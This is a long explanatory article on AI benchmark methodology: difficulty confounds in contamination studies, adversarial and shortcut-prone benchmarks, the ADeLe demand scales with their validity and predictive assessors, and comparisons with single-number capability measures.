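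A hypothetical model that has memorised nothing gets 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones right. The original test has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, so the model scores 72 + 10 = 82. If the rewriting makes 30 of the easy items hard, the new test has 50 of each, and the model scores 45 + 25 = 70, a 12-point drop caused only by the harder items.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a second model would get 80% of unseen easy items and 40% of unseen hard ones, but has memorised enough of the original test to gain ten points at each level. It also scores 82 on that test. If the rewritten items all happen to be easy, it scores 80 on them, and the evaluator sees hardly any sign of contamination.

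To separate the two effects, keep the earlier weights $w(d)$ and success rates $p(d)$ for the original items, and write $w'(d)$ and $p'(d)$ for the rewritten ones. The fall in the score is then

$$S - S' = \sum_d w'(d)\,[p(d)-p'(d)] + \sum_d [w(d)-w'(d)]\,p(d)$$

The first sum compares items of equal difficulty, so memorisation would show up there. The second sum comes entirely from the change in the mix. The two sums are 0 and 12 points for the first model, and 10 and −8 points for the second model.

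This works only if the evaluator has a measure of difficulty that contamination hasn't affected. If difficulty is the share of models that fail an item, and many of those models have seen the original test, its items will look easier than they are. Measuring difficulty by the number of digits avoids this problem but works only for sums.

### Contaminating models on purpose

*Contamination Budget* measures the effect of deliberately leaking test items. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues took nine open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters and a test of 500 items, with 100 at each of five difficulty levels. They had a budget of 500 training examples, all drawn from the test, and could use every item once, 50 items ten times each, and so on up to a single item 500 times. They repeated this for additions, anagrams and two multiple-choice tests, the general MMLU-Pro and the medical MedMCQA.

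More repetition raised the scores on the leaked items. After one exposure, the models solved 46% of the anagrams they had previously failed at the easiest level and 8% at the hardest. After 40 exposures, they solved 81% and 89%, though by then the budget covered only two or three items per level. Heavy repetition also made the models worse at additions and anagrams they hadn't been shown, but barely changed their scores on unrelated tests.

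In one exception, models trained on MMLU items did better on the hardest MedMCQA questions. Their accuracy rose to as much as 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. The researchers think the models had learnt to pick an option even when unsure. Practice with the format raised the score even though no MedMCQA questions had leaked.

These experiments show how someone could inflate a score, but not how much contamination inflates the scores of commercial models. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, dispute the common assumption that a small leak makes a benchmark invalid. They trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters and showed them test items up to 144 times. A model could forget even items it had seen 144 times if it then trained on enough other data, more than five times the amount a standard rule recommends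 for its size. Many modern models train on that much, and Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the data from the beginning of its training.

The two results are compatible. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues leaked the items in a final round of training just before the test, so the models had no time to forget them, while Bordt and colleagues studied leaks diluted by a long training run. An old test scattered around the web is therefore probably less of a concern than a developer who trains a model on test items near the end of its training.

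Researchers can also look for contamination without rewriting the questions. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) put other examples from the same dataset in front of an item. The examples usually make a model more confident if the dataset is new to it, but can make the model less confident if it trained on the dataset. The method compares the same items with and without the examples, so a change in the difficulty mix can't explain the result.

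Newly written questions are another option, though their difficulty may again differ from that of the published ones. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found no detectable difference between published questions and new ones written by experts. This is mildly reassuring, but the models scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear. An advantage from memorisation could also have gone unnoticed if the new questions were slightly easier.

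### Items chosen because models failed them

Difficulty causes a similar confusion with "adversarial" benchmarks, which designers build from items that earlier models got wrong. Models score lower on these harder items, and people can mistake the drop for evidence that the models were never as good as they had thought. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo examined this with image classifiers in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (2023). In one example, accuracy on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 is 77% for the original mix of difficulties and 69% for an adversarial one.

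The adversarial test has more hard images, which lowers average accuracy. The designers also train models on the harder collection, which can make them better at hard images and sometimes worse at easy ones. Plotting accuracy against difficulty separates these two effects, which the average combines.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also show when the original score can be recovered. If the designers add hard images by sampling at random from those at each difficulty level, the success rates $p(d)$ stay the same, and anyone who knows the old weights can calculate the old average. If the designers pick hard images of a particular kind, such as ones with confusing backgrounds, the success rates at each level change and the calculation no longer works. In experiments with CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, the method recovered the original performance, although some models lost accuracy on easy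 images, especially when few were left in the new collection.

Humanity's First Exam is partly adversarial in this sense. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. The exam's failure rates are therefore likely to be higher than those for simple questions in general, and nobody can convert one rate into the other because the original weights are unknown. The selection also puts those five models at a disadvantage against models that weren't used in it.

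Selecting items this way is still a good method for finding faults in models, as long as the designers make sure that the items are hard for models in particular and not for everyone. Sung, Gor and colleagues propose a score for this in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, based on how people and models each do on the items. They note that an adversarial dataset can become obsolete as models improve.

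### Answers that give themselves away

A model may also get an item right for the wrong reason without having seen it before. Psychologists call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its questioner. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), Pacchiardi, Cheke, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked for such cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained very simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from features such as single words and pairs of words in the question. A classifier like this can't reason about law or space, so if it does well, the items contain a shortcut.

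They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On a test with two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.6 means 80% correct. Kappa was above 0.2, the usual threshold for small but detectable agreement, on nine of the 19 benchmarks. It exceeded 0.6 on two of them, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial reasoning.

It is harder to establish whether language models use the shortcuts. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared 44 models' results on items that the classifiers predicted correctly with their results on the other items. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the predictable items, but none of these differences was significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons. The predictable items may also be easier. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt this, because only some model families did better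 on them. But several families had only two models, tested on five benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed a real effect in them. A convincing test would change the telltale words without changing the difficulty, then check whether the models' answers change.

### How far the difficulty measures reach

All of these experiments depend on a measure of difficulty, and the measures work best for tasks like anagrams and addition, which are less typical of what people ask chatbots than medical questions are. In *Contamination Budget*, with one exposure per item, the correlation between difficulty and success in fixing an error was −0.98 for anagrams and −0.95 for addition, but 0.05 for MMLU-Pro and 0.10 for MedMCQA. The authors think this is because the items in these two multiple-choice tests are all fairly hard. That may be right, but it's also possible that the share of models failing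 a medical question is a poor measure of what makes it hard.

Human ratings don't fully solve the problem either. People can judge how hard a sum looks, but Kelly and colleagues' mug example shows that a good model can fail at a task that is trivial for a person. The ratings in the 2024 study also reflect the expectations of mostly non-expert participants, so a chemist would probably rate the chemistry questions quite differently.

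New models appear faster than studies can test them. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, and *Contamination Budget* suggests repeating its experiments on reasoning models and agents. Zhou and colleagues released their items, the models' answers and their code, so other researchers can run the same questions on current models to see whether they still get easy ones wrong.

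## Testing the tests: what 20 benchmarks demand

DeepSeek-R1 averages 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Someone who knows only this number has to give the model the same 79.8% chance on every AIME problem, even if one is easy and another very hard. To make better predictions, they would need a measure of difficulty that works for geometry, law and chemistry as well as arithmetic.

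Lexin Zhou, who led the 2024 study of unreliable models, tried to build such a measure with Hernández-Orallo and 24 other researchers. The AIME example comes from their paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which they released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. They call their set of labelled test items ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

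### Eighteen scales

The researchers label every item on 18 scales. Eleven cover capabilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The last two are atypicality (how unusual the item is) and volume (how long a competent person would need for it). Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, and a rubric describes each level with three example items. In a classic test of false belief, Sally looks for her marble where she left it, although Anne has moved it. That item may be level 4 for working out what other people believe and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

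An item is roughly at level $l$ if a group of $10^l$ people has a better than 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. About one person in four can solve a level 1 item, and about one in 330 can solve a level 3 item. The scale still refers to people, but unlike the scale in item response theory, it doesn't shift when new AI systems come out.

Labelling 16,108 items on 18 scales takes 289,944 judgements, so the researchers had GPT-4o make them. Five people labelled a sample of 900 and settled their differences by the Delphi method, in which raters revise their judgements after seeing everyone else's. GPT-4o's agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually treat 0.7 as good. Some of that agreement was easy to reach because both the people and GPT-4o put more than half of the sampled items at level 0 on the scales for spatial reasoning and for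 modelling other minds.

### From labels to abilities

The items come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and the researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on every item. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they keep only the items that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. As in item response theory, they take the level at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability.

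Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 items in that analysis correctly. If an evaluator added 500 copies of each level 5 item to the test, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

To fit the curve, the researchers add an imaginary point at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it half of the total weight. This assumption matters for the strongest models, which still often succeeded at level 5. Any ability estimate above 5 depends heavily on how the curve gets from the hardest real items to the imaginary point.

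In the resulting profiles, larger models mostly score higher on knowledge. Models trained to reason step by step are better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. They also seem better at modelling other minds, but only about 300 items test this.

The researchers use a made-up case with four abilities to show what a profile is for. The system's ability levels are (1, 2, 4, 2), and the item's demand levels are (0, 4, 1, 0). The system is two levels short on the second ability, so they predict that it will fail, and they can say why. Averages would be misleading because the system's mean ability, 2.25, is higher than the item's mean demand, 1.25.

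This prediction assumes that the system's strengths can't make up for its weakness. In one of their simpler methods, the researchers turn the gap $x$ between each ability and demand into a probability with the basic logistic curve, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. For the four abilities this gives 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the system has a 12% chance of success. But the geometric mean, one of the averages the researchers tried, gives 52%, which doesn't predict failure. How abilities combine has to be learned from data.

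### What the benchmarks measure

The researchers also use the labels to check construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capability its designers say it does. They look for two faults. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its items don't cover a good range of levels of the claimed capability, and it lacks specificity if they also demand other things.

In a 2026 summary of the project, the ADeLe Team gives validity percentages for 14 of the benchmarks. SciBench, a set of college science problems, has the highest at 40%, followed by Omni-Math at 33%, ChemLLMBench at 25%, and MMLU-Pro and Math at 17% each. The other nine get 0%, including the SAT, the law school admission test LSAT and a benchmark called "Reasoning". The team doesn't define the percentage in the summary, but the figures fit the number of capabilities a benchmark both claims to measure and actually measures, divided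 by the total number it claims to measure or actually measures. For SciBench, that would be two out of five.

A benchmark that scores 0% may still demand plenty of reasoning, because it fails the sensitivity check if all its items demand about the same amount. The scores also depend on how the designers' claims were translated into the 18 scales. TimeQA and TempReason, which both get 0%, test reasoning about dates and durations, but none of the scales is specifically about time. The percentages are a good reason to distrust a benchmark's name, but they don't show that nine of the 14 are useless.

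Demand labels are more convincing when they explain a particular result. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* includes an example from OlymMATH, a collection of olympiad problems split into an easy and a hard set. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 61.8% on the easy set and 13.3% on the hard one. Someone could use these scores to argue either that the model can reason or that it can't. The reasoning demands cluster around level 3 in the easy set and level 4 in the hard set, which is about where this model's success rate falls most steeply. Most items in MATH500, which developers have often cited as evidence of reasoning, are at levels 2 and 3.

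Designers can also change a benchmark's difficulty without changing the ability it requires, for example by putting more simple steps in each item. If a model gets 95% of additions right and each item requires ten correct additions, the model passes only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the items, though no single addition is harder. The volume scale is meant to capture this.

Multiple-choice options make a test easier. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 40% with no options, 46% with ten and 55% with four. The researchers record this in a 19th label, unguessability, which is the percentage chance that a guess is wrong, so a question with four options gets 75.

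### Predicting success on new items

For each of the 15 models, the researchers trained an assessor, a separate model that predicts whether the first one will get an item right. The assessor uses only the 19 labels, not the question itself. It is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it takes about four seconds to train on a laptop chip. The researchers compared it with two assessors that use the text of the question. One was a small Llama model that they fine-tuned, which took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The other was a random forest that used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.

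They scored the assessors by AUROC, which is the probability that an assessor gives a higher chance of success to a random item the model got right than to a random item it got wrong. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect assessor gets 1. A benchmark average also gets 0.5, because it gives the same prediction for every item.

| Items to predict | Demand labels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
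| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

(The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.)

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand labels tell successes from failures as well as the fine-tuned model does. Their probabilities are more accurate, with an average error of about one percentage point, compared with four for the fine-tuned model. They also do better than the fine-tuned model on unseen tasks and benchmarks, which is what matters to someone with a new kind of problem.

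The demand-based assessor is weaker on reasoning models than its averages suggest. On unseen benchmarks, it scored 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, the strongest model in the study. The researchers attribute this mainly to a shortage of items hard enough for o1, which is plausible, but they would need harder items to show it.

They also tried a much cruder label, asking GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. This single rating gets an AUROC of 0.73 on new items and about 0.70 on unseen tasks and unseen benchmarks. On unseen benchmarks, the full set of 19 labels gets 0.75, only about 0.05 more than the single rating. Six of the labels get 0.74 there, although the most useful labels differ between model families. The full profile seems more valuable for explaining a model's failures than for predicting them.

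### Time horizons, the Epoch index and the AGI percentage

The ADeLe Team complains that the field has meanwhile taken up new single-number measures. The most influential is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times people on tasks, mostly in software, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The ADeLe Team considers this very similar to its own volume scale and objects that a single dimension has limited power to explain and predict.

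METR's time horizon is close to what Hernández-Orallo has been asking for, since it reports a level of difficulty instead of an average. It also bases the difficulty on human working times instead of a language model's labels. Volume ranked only eighth in importance among the 19 labels, but ADeLe consists mostly of exam-style questions, so that ranking is weak evidence about tasks that take hours.

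METR acknowledged in "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (2025) that its tasks are tidier than much real work, since a program can score them automatically and they don't involve dealing with other people. A time horizon is a reasonable way to follow progress in software, but it doesn't show the length of legal or medical work that one can hand over to a model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The ADeLe Team objects that the index inherits item response theory's dependence on the sample and has only one dimension. But the index can compare models that took different tests, which is useful because developers publish few scores on the same benchmarks.

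Its defenders can also point out that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI summed up his analysis in the title "Benchmark scores = general capability + Claudiness", with "Claudiness" being a lesser pattern named after Anthropic's Claude models. The ADeLe Team replies that he used mostly mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, and that this kind of analysis finds only the abilities on which models differ, not those they all have or all lack. Results have also varied with the sample. Hernández-Orallo and Ryan Burnell found three underlying abilities in language models in 2023, while David Ilić found one.

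In "A Definition of AGI" (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models in ten categories, based on a theory of human abilities, and added the scores into a percentage. The ADeLe Team objects that the categories are not general scales, because a score in one still depends on which questions the evaluator chose and how hard they were. Hendrycks and colleagues publish the ten scores next to the total and warn that a model could reach 90% with no long-term memory. This is a good answer to the complaint about using a single number, but it doesn't address the one about scales.

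### How well the scales hold up

ADeLe's researchers chose their 18 scales in advance, drawing on psychology and earlier lists of machine abilities. Good predictions show the scales are useful, but another set might have predicted results just as well. The ADeLe Team partly concedes this, saying the initial choice matters little provided someone then tests which scales predict a given model's results.

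*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), which Hernández-Orallo co-authored, started from a different list of 18 capabilities, with more on memory and self-control. Prunty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash label about 19,500 benchmark items. They dropped two capabilities for which the two models' labels were almost unrelated: attention and inhibitory control, and prospective memory (remembering to do something later). They merged the other 16 into eight, because items that demanded one capability tended to demand certain others.

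This doesn't mean that AI systems have eight abilities. If two demands always rise together in the test items, no analysis of the results can show which one caused a failure. Separating them would take new items that demand a lot of one and little of the other. ADeLe has very few items that demand only one thing, so its 18 abilities may be less distinct than they look on a chart.

Prunty and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about high agreement between raters. Even on capabilities where the two models' rankings of items were only moderately similar, their labels were within one level of each other at least 74% of the time. Raters can easily be that close on a six-point scale when most items are rated near the bottom.

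Using GPT-4o as the rater risks circularity, because it was also one of the 15 models tested. If it misread an item, it might both mislabel the item and get it wrong. The ADeLe paper found almost no overall relation between GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters and its wrong answers, but this check is weak because it used only about 50 items per scale. It is more reassuring that the AUROC on new items stayed at 0.84 when DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o as the rater. With a much smaller Llama model, it fell to 0.80.

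The age of the results is a bigger problem. All 15 models were out by early 2025, and o1 already got 84% of the items right. ADeLe's scales have no upper limit, but its items reach only about level 5. The researchers propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10 and new items from sources such as Humanity's Last Exam. Without these, ability estimates for the strongest current models would depend mostly on the imaginary point at level 20.

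A model can also have all the abilities that an item demands and still fail it, for example because it is too cautious to answer. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, another paper with Hernández-Orallo as last author, measure such tendencies, which they call propensities. More ability is never a disadvantage in their model, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. They give each item a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and the chance of success is high when the model's propensity $\theta$ lies between them:

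$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

Here $a$ sets how sharply success drops at the limits, and $A$ scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. In one example, a system has to choose the pot with more money but prefers red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a fairly strong preference for red and still choose correctly.

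Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether propensity labels improve predictions. They used 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, and told the models to be timid, neutral or overconfident. Adding propensities to the 18 ADeLe labels usually raised the AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03. They repeated the comparison with 12 models on six ordinary benchmarks from ADeLe. Adding propensities brought no significant gain on familiar benchmarks but an average gain of 0.019 on unseen ones, with improvements for ten of the 12 models.

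These gains are small, so capability labels work almost as well on their own for exam-style questions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for AI agents that work on long tasks or deal with people, but they haven't yet tested this.
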